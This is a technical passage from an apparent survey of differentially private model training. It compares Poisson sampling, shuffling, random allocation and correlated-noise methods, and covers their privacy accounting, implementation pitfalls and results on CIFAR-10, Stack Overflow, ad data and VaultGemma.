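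With 400 users per step, nobody takes part more than twice, so σ rises by a factor of √2 while the batch grows fourfold. The ratio therefore falls by a factor of 2.8 instead of 2. At ε ≈ 7.5, it drops to 0.0024, below the 0.004 of the amplified run with 100 users. At ε ≈ 1.6, it is 0.0096, above the amplified run's 0.007.

Kairouz and colleagues also report test accuracies for amplified DP-SGD and DP-FTRL with 100 users per step. Without noise, DP-SGD reached 24.89% and DP-FTRL reached 25.15%.

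| ε, amplified DP-SGD | Accuracy | ε, DP-FTRL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.2 | 18.89% | 18.7 | 21.33% |
| 7.5 | 18.30% | 7.8 | 20.22% |
| 3.9 | 17.94% | 4.2 | 18.49% |
| 2.4 | 17.48% | 2.6 | 17.60% |
| 1.6 | 17.13% | 1.8 | 16.52% |

DP-FTRL was more accurate than amplified DP-SGD at every ε above about 2.6 and less accurate below that. Both were far less accurate than training without noise, because 100 users per step is a very small batch for private training.

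In a second experiment, Kairouz and colleagues fixed the accuracy and compared how many users per step each method needed. For a target of 24.5%, DP-SGD with 100 users could use a σ of at most 0.007, which gives a meaningless ε of about 18 million. Raising σ and the number of users in proportion improves privacy and keeps the noise-batch ratio the same, so they assumed that accuracy would also stay the same. When they checked this by increasing both tenfold, accuracy rose slightly for both methods. The table gives their projections for larger batches.

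| Users in the dataset | Method | Users per step | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342,477 | Amplified DP-SGD | all | 9.4 |
| 342,477 | DP-FTRL | 5,060 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | Amplified DP-SGD | 9,560 | 8.1 |
| 1,000,000 | DP-FTRL | 3,850 | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | Amplified DP-SGD | 17,100 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | DP-FTRL | 10,300 | 3.6 |

Tripling the number of users reduces the batch that amplified DP-SGD needs from the whole dataset to under 1% of it. This is because, under the Poisson formula, a larger batch can't lower μ below √n/N divided by the tolerable ratio. With a tolerable ratio of 0.00007, that limit is √1,600/(342,477 × 0.00007) ≈ 1.7 for the real dataset and about 0.57 for a million users.

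With amplification, the million-user run has ε = 8.1 at σ = 0.67 and 9,560 users per step. In a fixed order, each person would take part up to 16 times. Without amplification, μ would then be √16/0.67 ≈ 6, and the same noise would give an ε of about 45.

### Language models

Scaling laws predict how a model's loss falls as its size, data and computation grow. McKenna and colleagues fitted such laws for private training. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, at 18 noise levels and without noise. Each run used batches of 1,024 texts and lasted up to 128,000 steps. From these runs they estimated the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio. They used an accounting program to calculate the ratio for any ε, dataset size and batch size, so they could predict the loss of runs that would have needed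 too much computation to carry out.

The accounting used either Poisson sampling or fixed batches, whichever needed less noise, so the predictions include amplification wherever it helps. The next table gives the lowest predicted loss at the point where more computation brings little benefit, for δ = 10⁻⁸ and one text per person.

| People | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 |
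| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

The same table can be used to price the loss of amplification. A fixed-order run has a ratio of √n/(√(NB)·μ), while a Poisson run on N′ people has √n/(N′μ). The two are equal when

N′ = √(NB).

Losing amplification is therefore like shrinking the dataset from N people to √(NB) people.

For 100 million people at ε = 4, the best predicted run has 330 million parameters and takes 49,000 steps with batches of 880,000. If the data is instead processed in a fixed order with the same batch size, the noise corresponds to that of an amplified run on √(10⁸ × 880,000) ≈ 9.4 million people. Based on the row for 10 million people, the lowest achievable loss then rises from 1.66 to about 2.8, and the best model size falls to about 49 million parameters. At a loss of 1.66, the model typically gives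 the correct word a probability of about 19%, compared with 6% at 2.8. Tightening the guarantee to ε = 1 while keeping amplification would raise the loss less, to 2.26.

Making up the difference with computation would take more than 100 times as much, or about 5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations instead of 4.4 × 10²². To restore the original ratio when training in a fixed order, each batch would need about 94 million texts, nearly the whole dataset.

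With amplification, by contrast, McKenna and colleagues found that extra computation soon brings almost no improvement unless ε or the number of people also grows. For 100 million people at ε = 1, this happens beyond about 5 × 10²¹ operations. Part of the reason is that, under the Poisson formula, a bigger batch no longer reduces the noise-batch ratio once σ is large.

Noise also changes how a trainer should use a given amount of computation. At 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The best private runs typically process 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, while the usual advice for ordinary training is 20. Choosing the model size, batch size and number of steps well reduced computation by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with the baseline configurations. A trainer who loses amplification should therefore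 choose all three again, because adding noise to the old configuration wastes computation.

These predictions depend on the assumption that batch size affects the loss only through the noise-batch ratio. McKenna and colleagues found that this does not hold exactly. At medium and high noise, physically smaller batches gave a lower loss at the same ratio, although batches of 2,048 and 8,192 behaved almost identically. They could not explain why smaller batches did better. The laws also cover only one family of models trained from scratch, and fine-tuning an existing model may follow different ones. The estimate of 2.8 is therefore best read as an indication of scale.

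### How much amplification could offer

The factor √(N/B) by which fixed-order noise exceeds Poisson noise grows without limit as the dataset grows, but it only applies when σ is large. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (January 2026) proves a limit on how far random batches can reduce σ. For one shuffled pass of b steps, at least one of two things must hold:

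σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln b), or κ ≥ (1/√8)·(1 − 1/√(4π ln b)).

Here κ measures how much better than random guessing an observer can do. With random guessing, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 1, and the best test lowers that sum by at least √2·κ. With b = 1,000, the noise threshold is 0.27, and below it an observer can lower the sum to about 0.55. Poisson sampling has the same noise threshold, but its bound on κ is about 37% smaller because each example has about a 1/e chance of never entering a batch during the pass.

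The proof uses an observer who looks at the largest of the b outputs, as in the earlier lower bounds for shuffling. The largest of b standard normal draws is typically no more than √(2 ln b). The target shifts one output by 1/σ standard deviations. If 1/σ exceeds √(2 ln b), a cutoff of 1/σ detects the target at least half the time and rarely gives a false alarm.

The threshold falls very slowly as the dataset grows. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for the 1.3 million images of ImageNet and 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion images. For a guarantee of μ = 0.5, one fixed-order pass needs σ = 2, so on ImageNet shuffling or Poisson sampling could reduce the noise by at most a factor of about 8, although √(N/B) is about 71.

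The theorem assumes that an observer sees every noisy update and knows the sum of all the other gradients in each batch, and that the target's clipped gradient has the maximum length. It covers only a single pass. It therefore limits the guarantee that anyone can prove under the standard definition, and a realistic attacker might learn much less. Amplification can still be worthwhile, since reducing the noise by even a factor of 5 can greatly improve a model.

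At the threshold, the noise is so low that random batches give almost no more privacy than reading the data in a fixed order. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the threshold is σ = 0.29. One shuffled pass then has an ε of at least 19.5, within 0.01 of the upper bound for a fixed order. After ten passes, ε is at least 103.7.

Even this small amount of noise can reduce accuracy substantially. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* tested this by training ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for 25 shuffled passes, with σ at the threshold for each batch size.

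| Batch size | σ | σ/B | Accuracy without noise or clipping | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 0.0023 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.0006 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.0001 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

Poisson sampling gave similar results. The drop in accuracy follows the noise-batch ratio, not σ, which is highest in the row with the smallest drop. But with the number of passes fixed, larger batches mean fewer training steps, so the middle batch size gave the best private model. The experiments probably overstate the drop in accuracy because they kept optimizer settings chosen for training without noise.

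## Making randomly sampled batches practical

Engineers who control their own data pipeline can usually restore amplification and avoid most of the extra noise and computation. The work required depends on where the data are stored. A dataset in memory needs little more than a different sampler. A shuffled pipeline needs new batch boundaries and a new privacy accountant, and a system that trains on people's phones depends on the phones taking part in the sampling.

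### Small datasets and batches of constant size

For datasets that fit in memory, Opacus provides Poisson sampling and a matching accountant. The batches vary in size, but the program can split each one into chunks of, say, 64 examples, filling the last chunk with blank examples. It can then sum the clipped gradients from all the chunks and add the noise once. Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, points out that this padding doesn't change the gradient sum, so it doesn't affect the privacy guarantee.

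The number of chunks still varies from step to step, which is inconvenient when thousands of chips must run in sync. Large systems therefore set a maximum batch size, B_max. They pad smaller batches to that size and truncate larger ones by dropping the surplus examples. Truncation, unlike padding, changes the gradient sum, so it needs its own privacy accounting.

In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues made B_max so large that truncation almost never happens, and counted the small remaining probability towards δ. If n steps of ordinary Poisson sampling are (ε, δ)-private, then with truncation

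δ_total ≤ δ + n(1 + e^ε) · Pr[Binom(N, p) > B_max],

where Binom(N, p) is the random batch size before truncation. They kept the added term below δ/100,000, and the required σ hardly changed. These are some of the limits they used for a dataset of online ads:

| Expected batch size | B_max | Average share of padding |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,328 | 23% |
| 8,192 | 9,007 | 9% |
| 65,536 | 67,754 | 3% |
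| 262,144 | 266,475 | 2% |

Padding wastes almost a quarter of the computation for the smallest batches but very little for the large batches that private training favors.

### Why truncation can double the sensitivity

Suppose a batch has room for 1,000 examples and the sampler has already drawn 1,000 examples other than the target. If it also draws the target, the target can only enter by replacing one of them. A full batch therefore has twice the usual sensitivity, just as a fixed-size sample does.

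Adding the whole overflow probability to δ treats every overflow as a complete loss of privacy. In fact, the target is usually absent from the overflowing batch, and the noise still offers some protection if it is present. Ganesh's analysis uses this by distinguishing two cases at each step:

- With probability Pr[Binom(N − 1, p) < B_max], the other examples leave room for the target. The step then counts as an ordinary Poisson step, with sampling probability p and sensitivity ζ.
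- Otherwise, the batch is full without the target. The step then has sensitivity 2ζ, and the target enters with probability

q = (B_max/N) · Pr[Binom(N, p) ≥ B_max + 1] / Pr[Binom(N − 1, p) ≥ B_max].

The accountant calculates the privacy loss distribution in each case and mixes the two in these proportions. Google's open-source dp_accounting library includes this calculation. Overflow still has to be fairly rare, since doubling the sensitivity of a step has the same effect as halving its noise. But B_max can be closer to the expected batch size than under the simpler method, so less computation goes to padding.

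The analysis assumes that the program chooses at random which examples to drop. It covers add/remove, zero-out and replace-one adjacency. The guarantee depends on N, which add/remove adjacency normally treats as private, so Ganesh advises against using the add/remove version when other private computations run on the same data. The zero-out version avoids this problem, although its bound is slightly loose.

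### Random allocation for pipelines that already shuffle

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, show that a pipeline that already shuffles its whole dataset can switch to random allocation, with each example assigned independently to one step of the pass, by changing only where each batch ends:

1. Shuffle the data as before.
2. Draw the size of the first batch, B₁, from Binom(N, 1/b), and take that many examples from the front.
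3. Draw the size of the second batch from Binom(N − B₁, 1/(b − 1)), and take the next examples in order.
4. Continue in the same way. The last batch takes whatever is left.

With N = 100,000 and b = 100, three batches might have 1,012, 968 and 1,035 examples. The loader still reads the shuffled data from beginning to end, and every example occurs exactly once per pass. Padding and a maximum batch size work as they do for Poisson sampling, again with a small addition to δ.

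This change makes the privacy analysis tractable because, unlike in a shuffled pass, the other examples' positions don't depend on the target's. The analysis can even tell the observer where all of them are. After subtracting their gradients, the observer has b noisy numbers, which in the worst case follow

P = (1/b) · Σₜ N(eₜ, σ²I) with the target,

Q = N(0, σ²I) with the blank.

As before, eₜ has a 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere. Chua and colleagues prove that no dataset or choice of gradients leaks more than this pair, and that some dataset leaks exactly as much. Random allocation is therefore at least as private as shuffling or a fixed order for every ε and σ. Nobody has found a pair with both properties for shuffling.

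Shuffling can have a much larger δ than random allocation. With σ = 0.4, 10,000 steps and ε = 4, the test based on the largest output gives a lower bound on δ of 0.226 for shuffling, but only about 0.00001 for random allocation. Chua and colleagues found that such lower bounds are close to the true values for random allocation.

In a 2025 conference talk on the method, Chua and colleagues classified samplers by whether they are independent across examples and across steps. Poisson sampling is independent across both, fixed-size sampling only across steps, random allocation only across examples, and shuffling across neither. The comparison suggests that independence across examples matters more for privacy than independence across steps.

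The accounting is harder than for Poisson sampling because the steps within a pass are not independent. Chua and colleagues estimate δ by simulation. They draw many sets of b outputs from P and calculate L, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between P and Q, for each set. They then average max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)) over the sets, and do the same with P and Q exchanged. When δ is tiny, almost every draw contributes zero, so they sample only from a region that contains all the draws that could contribute. They also save time by drawing only selected values from the sorted list of outputs and bounding the rest. This gives an upper limit on δ that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

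Every pass needs a fresh allocation, because the observer could otherwise average the outputs across passes, as with data that are shuffled only once.

### Where random allocation leaks less than Poisson sampling, and where more

Poisson sampling uses some examples much more often than others. In the worked example with k = 10 and n = 1,000, about one example in 300 appears in at least 20 batches. When there is little noise, an observer can mostly tell which steps used the target. The privacy loss is then roughly the number of those steps divided by 2σ², so a few heavily used examples determine the guarantee.

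*Less Random, More Private* considers schemes in which examples draw their steps independently. It proves that, at both very low and very high noise, the best such scheme uses each example at exactly k of the n steps, with every set of k steps equally likely. Assigning each example one step per pass comes close but allows fewer participation patterns. At high noise, the privacy loss depends mainly on the average sampling probability at each step, so Poisson sampling does almost as well.

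The next table gives the σ needed for four of the more than 60 settings in that comparison, with δ close to 10⁻⁵. The last two columns are for the exactly-k scheme, each with a different accountant.

| ε | Steps n | Uses k | Poisson | Exactly k, faster accountant | Exactly k, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 176 | 3 | 0.560 | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| 8 | 391 | 10 | 0.691 | 0.654 | 0.639 |
| 1.26 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
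| 1 | 906 | 297 | 36.9 | 40.7 | 37.0 |

The largest saving, 9.6%, is in the first row. The third row has the same n and k as the worked example, where a fixed order would need σ ≈ 9.6. Using either random scheme instead of a fixed order therefore matters far more than which random scheme is used.

The faster accountant (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) treats the k uses as k separate allocations and combines their privacy losses. This gives a valid bound but can overestimate the total loss. In the worst setting, it required 20.5% more noise than Poisson sampling. The simulation avoids this overestimate but took between 12 minutes and 12 hours per setting on 16 to 32 processor cores. *Less Random, More Private* includes no training runs and relies on earlier findings that models trained with the two schemes perform equally well at the same noise level.

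*Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026) shows that random allocation can also leak more than Poisson sampling. Under Poisson sampling, an observer who finds no trace of the target in any output can't be sure that the target is missing from the dataset, because the sampler may have skipped it. Under random allocation, a target in the dataset must have been in some batch, so the lack of any trace is stronger evidence that it is missing. For ε above about 1 in a single pass, or about k in k passes, the δ for this kind of evidence is positive under random allocation but zero under Poisson sampling.

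The difference doesn't always change the published δ, because that δ has to cover both evidence of presence and evidence of absence. But it makes a Poisson accountant unsafe for random allocation, because an accountant that combines many passes uses the whole curve of δ against ε. Feldman and Shenfeld proved in 2025 that Poisson sampling at a slightly higher rate gives a valid bound, and that the increase needed becomes negligible in long runs. Che and Xu show that some increase is unavoidable.

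They also find that, for evidence of presence, Poisson values are valid for random allocation at whole-number Rényi orders from 2 upwards. The order is a parameter of Rényi differential privacy that sets how much weight rare outputs get. At orders below 1.5, the Poisson values are too small in long passes.

In *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, van Dijk and Ertan (2026) derive a formula for a single pass that bounds δ at ε = 0 without simulation. This δ is the most by which any test can push the sum of its false-alarm and miss rates below 1. The formula applies only if σ ≥ √(3/ln b), which is 0.66 for 1,000 steps. As with shuffled batches, no meaningful guarantee is possible below 0.27, and the formula doesn't cover values between 0.27 and 0.66.

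The bound is also conservative. At σ = 1, it requires about 1.14 million steps to guarantee δ = 0.01, although van Dijk and Ertan's numerical checks imply that the true δ is about 0.0005. They prove that, over many long passes with fixed σ, the guarantee approaches the same μ as for Poisson sampling.

### Poisson sampling on very large datasets

For data that don't fit in memory, *Scalable DP-SGD* describes how to prepare Poisson batches before training starts. Many machines work in parallel, each on its own part of the dataset:

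1. For each example, draw the list of steps that will use it. Instead of flipping n coins, the program draws the gap to the next use from a geometric distribution, whose mean is 1/p.
2. Write one copy of the example for each of those steps.
3. Group the copies by step.
4. Truncate each group at random to B_max, or pad it with examples of weight zero.

The training program can then read the batches in order. Preparing all the batches in advance takes about as much storage as k copies of the dataset, and the stored batches must stay as secret as the random seed.

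Google avoided this preparation when it trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data loader drew truncated Poisson batches during training and was about as fast as a standard one. Preparing the batches beforehand would only have complicated data handling and storage.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens, in sequences of 1,024 |
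| Steps n | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size B | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, zero-out adjacency |

Each of 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step, so a batch could hold up to 524,288 sequences. This limit was almost nine standard deviations above the expected batch size, so truncation practically never happened, and padding took up less than 2% of each batch.

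Sampling greatly reduced VaultGemma's ε. The run's batches add up to about four passes over the data. If training had gone through the data in a fixed order instead, using some sequences five times, the same σ would give μ ≈ 3.6, or an ε of about 29 at the same δ.

The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so someone whose text fills many sequences gets much weaker protection than ε = 2. The team also included some documents in the training mixture up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record.

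VaultGemma performs about as well as GPT-2, a non-private model of similar size released about five years earlier. On a test of easy science questions, VaultGemma answered 51.8% correctly, GPT-2 51.1%, and the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size 71.3%. When prompted with the beginnings of about a million training texts, VaultGemma did not reproduce any of the continuations, even approximately.

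The team took its clipping and noise functions from JAX Privacy, Google's library for private training, and built the sampler into its own data pipeline.

### How the choice of sampler affects training

Chua and colleagues used their large-scale sampler to compare networks with 78 million parameters, trained for the ad-click task on most of a dataset of 46 million examples. With the same σ, truncated Poisson sampling and shuffling before every pass gave models of similar quality.

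With the same privacy guarantee, Poisson sampling did better than shuffling when ε was small, even though the noise for shuffling came from optimistic lower bounds. Shuffling did slightly better when ε was large.

Without noise or clipping, Poisson sampling gave worse models than shuffling. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because Poisson sampling misses some examples. About 37% of the dataset is still undrawn after one pass, but less than 1% after five.

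*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* added random allocation to the comparison, training for one pass over the ad-click data and one pass over 16 million online shopping records. Random allocation matched shuffling, and both did clearly better than Poisson sampling, when there was no noise or the noise multiplier was at most 0.001, which is far too small for useful privacy. Between 0.1 and 0.4, the three samplers gave similar models. At the noise levels private training needs, the choice between Poisson sampling and random allocation can therefore depend on the privacy guarantee and the engineering work.

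### Phones that choose when to take part

In a federated system, the phones can do the sampling themselves. In Random Check-Ins, each phone picks its step in advance, which Chua and colleagues point out is essentially random allocation. The original analysis of Random Check-Ins relied on theorems about shuffling, so its guarantees were no better than theirs. Che and Xu's result for whole-number Rényi orders also covers check-ins, so the newer accounting can help.

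Phones that decide at every step whether to join don't have to predict when a chosen step will take place. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffled Check-Ins* (Liew, Hasegawa and Takahashi, 2022) describes a protocol in which the server announces each step and every phone flips a biased coin to decide whether to join. A phone that joins adds noise to its own report and sends it to a trusted shuffling service, which removes the sender's identity. Nobody has to trust the training server, but each report needs enough noise to give some protection by itself, which reduces accuracy compared with having a trusted server add noise to the sum.

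The training server can count the anonymous reports, so the standard formulas for Poisson sampling don't apply. Liew and colleagues instead calculate the guarantee for every possible number of reports and weight each result by its probability. They note that an earlier analysis of combined sampling and shuffling was wrong because it ignored the count.

Coin flips on the phones also handle uneven availability. Suppose every phone joins with probability 0.0025. At three in the morning, about 1,000 of the 400,000 available phones take part, and at midday about 50 of 20,000. Even at midday, no phone takes part with probability above 0.0025, so the server has a valid upper bound on p. But the server no longer controls the batch size. With the same σ, the average update has 20 times as much noise at midday as at night, so the operator would probably train mostly at night.

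### Dummy contributions

In *Counting on Dummies*, Feldman and colleagues use one method to solve the problems of visible counts and truncated batches. Before anyone counts a batch, the system adds a random number of dummy contributions, each with a gradient of zero. It draws this number from a public distribution but keeps it secret, so the observer sees only the total count.

Suppose the sampler draws 1,003 real examples, including the target, and the system adds 32 dummies. The observer counts 1,035. If the target were missing, the same total could come from 1,002 real examples and 33 dummies. As long as 32 and 33 dummies are almost equally likely, the total reveals very little.

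The dummies also keep truncation from doubling the sensitivity. When the total is 1,035, the two possible batches differ in one entry, which is the target in one batch and a dummy in the other. If the system cuts both to 1,000 entries in the same random way, they still differ in at most one entry. No other person's gradient takes the target's place, so the sum changes by at most ζ.

Calculating the noise for the published counts separately would be less safe. The same random draw determines the counts and hides the target in the gradient sums, so we can't simply add two separate guarantees. Feldman and colleagues analyze each count together with its gradient sum, as the output of one step. This joint analysis also requires fewer dummies, because the target affects a step's count only if the sampler draws the target for that step.

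In their numerical tests, masking the counts weakened the guarantee by less than 1% once the average number of dummies equaled the standard deviation of the batch size. For batches of 1,000 from 100,000 phones, that means about 31 dummies per step, or 3% more messages. This result assumes the number of dummies follows a well-tuned negative binomial distribution, which phones can generate without coordination. A simple binomial distribution had a higher but still modest overhead.

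If every phone may have to send dummies at every step, phones have to stay active even when they contribute no data. Feldman and colleagues therefore also analyze a version in which only the phones that join a step send dummies. Its overhead was practically the same for large batches and moderately higher for small ones. Both versions need a channel that hides who sent each message, so that real and dummy contributions look alike.

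Dummies are also useful in data centers. With Poisson sampling and the same average share of real examples per batch, truncation with dummies gave a substantially better guarantee than Ganesh's accounting gives for truncation without them. The method also works for random allocation, where the alternative is to set B_max high enough that the probability of overflow can be included in δ.

### Errors that void the guarantee

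A correct sampler isn't enough if later code reveals the size of the batch it drew. A DP-SGD step ends by dividing the noisy sum by the batch size. If the program divides by the actual size instead of the expected one, larger batches have less noise in every coordinate, so an observer can estimate the size from the spread of the noise. For a network with 550,000 parameters, this estimate is accurate to within about 0.1%, or one example in a batch of 1,000. Once the size is known, the batch gives no more privacy than a fixed-size sample.

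Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, analyze this error for a single step. In some settings, an observer who misses half of the true cases has a false-alarm rate below 20%, although the standard analysis implies a rate above 40%. They also tested the code of four published training methods on small datasets and measured more leakage from each method than the standard analysis allows.

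Their review of Opacus found that version 0.13.0 divided by the actual batch size. Later versions divided by the expected size Np, and versions 1.5 onwards round Np down to a whole number. Wang and colleagues object to these divisors too, because the two datasets have different values of N under add/remove adjacency, so the noise still differs slightly. Rounding can increase the difference. With N = 1,000,000 and p = 0.001, removing one example changes the rounded divisor from 1,000 to 999.

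This second objection doesn't apply under zero-out adjacency, where both datasets have the same N. Dividing by a public constant is then post-processing. The safest approach is to set the divisor to a fixed number in the configuration and report the guarantee under zero-out adjacency.

Several other mistakes are easy to make with these samplers:

- The program writes the actual batch sizes to a training log that other people can read. Timing and memory records can reveal them too.
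- The loss function averages over the real examples in a padded batch, which again divides by the actual batch size.
- The loss function ignores the padding weights. The published code for *Scalable DP-SGD* pads a batch with copies of its first example and gives them weight zero. Without the weights, that example could count about 300 times in a batch of 1,024 padded to 1,328.
- The program prepares random batches for one pass and repeats them in every later pass.
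- The program always drops the last examples of an oversized batch. Ganesh's accounting requires a random choice, although the simpler method of adding the overflow probability to δ does not.
- The network contains batch normalization layers, which rescale each example using averages over the whole batch. The target then changes the other examples' gradients as well, so clipping its own gradient no longer limits its effect on the sum.

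## Combining random batches with correlated noise

Random batches reduce the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee. Correlated noise partly cancels the noise from earlier steps, which reduces the harm that a given amount of noise does to the model. A trainer who controls the data pipeline can combine the two, but increasing the benefit from one usually reduces the benefit from the other.

### Why the two gains don't simply add

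Training with correlated noise adds C⁻¹Z to the list of clipped gradient sums, G. Z is independent Gaussian noise, and the strategy matrix C determines how much of the earlier noise each step cancels. An observer can multiply the noisy sums by C to get CG + Z. The noise in these outputs is independent again, but each gradient now affects several of them. If C has w bands (non-zero diagonals), one use of an example affects w consecutive outputs.

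Suppose there are two steps and C has 1s on the diagonal and 1/2 below it. The noise is z₁ at the first step and z₂ − z₁/2 at the second, so half of z₁ cancels out of the running total. After multiplying by C, the observer has the outputs g₁ + z₁ and g₁/2 + g₂ + z₂. An example with gradient 1 enters each batch with probability 0.01. If the first output is unusually high, the example was probably in the first batch, and the second output then probably contains a shift of 1/2. The probability that the example affected the second output therefore depends on the first output. Standard accounting needs independent steps, so it doesn't apply here.

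An early general solution, conditional composition, replaced p with a larger sampling probability that allows for what the observer may have learned from earlier outputs. According to Choquette-Choo and colleagues, the resulting ε can be much worse than with no amplification, and most mechanisms gained nothing from it in practice.

### Block-cyclic Poisson sampling

In *(Amplified) Banded Matrix Factorization*, Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues (2023) kept the standard accounting by splitting the data into w equal blocks and drawing each Poisson sample from a single block, taking the blocks in a fixed rotation.

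With w = 10, training can use an example from block 3 only at steps 3, 13, 23 and so on. If C has ten bands, using the example at step 3 affects outputs 3 to 12, and using it at step 13 affects outputs 13 to 22. These groups of outputs don't overlap, so each one is a separate Gaussian mechanism with its own random draw and its own noise. If every column of C has length 1, the sensitivity of each group is the clipping norm. Training therefore has the same privacy guarantee as DP-SGD with n/w steps and sampling probability wB/N.

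In the worked example, with N = 100,000, B = 1,000 and n = 1,000, each of the ten blocks has 10,000 examples. Training visits each block 100 times and draws an average of 1,000 examples per visit, so the sampling probability is 0.1. The privacy accounting therefore covers 100 steps at probability 0.1 instead of 1,000 steps at 0.01.

The approximation for Poisson sampling shows what this costs:

μ ≈ (wB/N)·√((n/w)(e^{1/σ²} − 1)) = √w · p√(n(e^{1/σ²} − 1)).

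Using ten bands multiplies μ by √10 at the same σ, so keeping μ at 1 requires raising σ from about 0.65 to 1.2. With 100 bands, the sampling probability reaches 1 and training is equivalent to using a fixed order, which requires σ = 3.16 for the same μ.

More bands also cancel more noise. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the running total of the gradient sums, in multiples of the clipping norm. The matrix C here is a simple one called the banded square root, whose columns contain 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, cut off after w entries and scaled to length 1.

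| Bands w | Sampling probability | Error at μ = 0.25 | Error at μ = 1 | Error at μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DP-SGD) | 0.01 | 32 | 14 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 33 | 11 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 35 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 38 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100 (no amplification) | 1 | 48 | 12 | 4.0 |

The values are approximate, especially for few bands at μ = 3, where the formula for μ is least accurate. Independent noise with full amplification does best at μ = 0.25, while at μ = 3 using all 100 bands does best, even though it gives up amplification. For values of μ in between, a moderate number of bands does better than either extreme. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found the same pattern with matrices optimised for low error, and they recommend choosing w separately for each guarantee.

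### Results on CIFAR-10 and Stack Overflow

In 2023, Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared three methods on CIFAR-10: DP-SGD with amplification, correlated noise without it, and their combination of the two. Each run made 20 passes over the training data in 2,000 steps, with δ = 10⁻⁵. They tuned every method separately for each ε and repeated the runs 12 times.

Correlated noise alone was more accurate than amplified DP-SGD above an ε of about 2. The combination was at least as accurate as either method at every ε. Between ε = 2 and ε = 5, it gained about one percentage point over correlated noise alone. Between about 0.5 and 2, where DP-SGD had been the better of the two older methods, it gained about three points. Below about 0.5, the best number of bands was one, which makes the combination the same as DP-SGD, so it had no advantage.

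These runs shuffled the data, but the privacy accounting for the amplified methods assumed Poisson sampling, so the models trained with those methods lacked the guarantees shown on the graph. The results can still be used to compare accuracy at a given σ if the choice of sampler has little effect on learning.

On Stack Overflow, with 1,000 users per step and six passes, the combination clearly beat both alternatives for ε from 1 to 8. The number of bands that minimised the expected error rose from 9 at ε = 1 to 64 at ε = 8. At ε = 16, correlated noise without amplification was best.

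*Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024) extended banded noise to longer runs. In every setting tested, its amplified version had a lower expected error than every alternative, including DP-SGD and several kinds of correlated noise without amplification.

The choice of matrix can greatly affect accuracy. In *Back to Square Roots* (2025), ten passes over CIFAR-10 with amplification at ε = 9 gave 44.6% accuracy for DP-SGD and 49.8% for the banded square root. A matrix C with few bands in its inverse, rather than in C itself, reached 61.8%. Block-cyclic sampling can't amplify privacy for that matrix, because each use of an example affects all later outputs.

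### Monte Carlo accounting

In *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms*, Choquette-Choo and colleagues avoid composition by analysing the whole run as one mechanism. Their method works for any lower-triangular C without negative entries. It uses random allocation but repeats the same batches in every pass. This gives up some privacy but leaves only b possible participation patterns for each example, where b is the number of steps in a pass. With ten passes of 100 steps, each example has 100 possible patterns, instead of the 100¹⁰ that a fresh allocation in each pass would give.

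In the worst case, the outputs after multiplication by C follow

P = (1/b) · Σᵢ N(mᵢ, σ²I) with the target,

Q = N(0, σ²I) with the blank.

Here mᵢ is the sum of C's columns i, b + i, 2b + i and so on, which is the total effect of an example assigned to step i. Monte Carlo accounting, the simulation method already described for random allocation with independent noise, draws many such outputs and estimates δ from their likelihood ratios. Computing each ratio requires summing only b terms.

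A search over σ then finds the least noise that meets the target. But an average over finitely many draws can be too low by chance, so it isn't yet a guarantee. The remedy, called estimate-verify-release, is to fix the target in advance, test the chosen σ and train only if it passes. If the test uses M draws and a threshold of δ₀, a mechanism whose true δ is τδ₀ or more passes with probability at most

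exp(−M(τ − 1)²δ₀ / (8τ/3 − 2/3)).

Choquette-Choo and colleagues used 100 million draws with δ₀ = 8 × 10⁻⁶ and τ = 1.25. With these settings, a mechanism with a true δ above 10⁻⁵ has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of passing.

They compared the expected error of random allocation with that of block-cyclic sampling over 16 passes of 128 steps, choosing the best number of bands for each. Block-cyclic sampling was slightly better up to ε = 4, and random allocation was better from ε = 8. At ε = 16, block-cyclic sampling was worse than no sampling, because Poisson draws can use an example more than once per pass. With random allocation, the fixed-order guarantee holds even if the assignment of examples to batches leaks.

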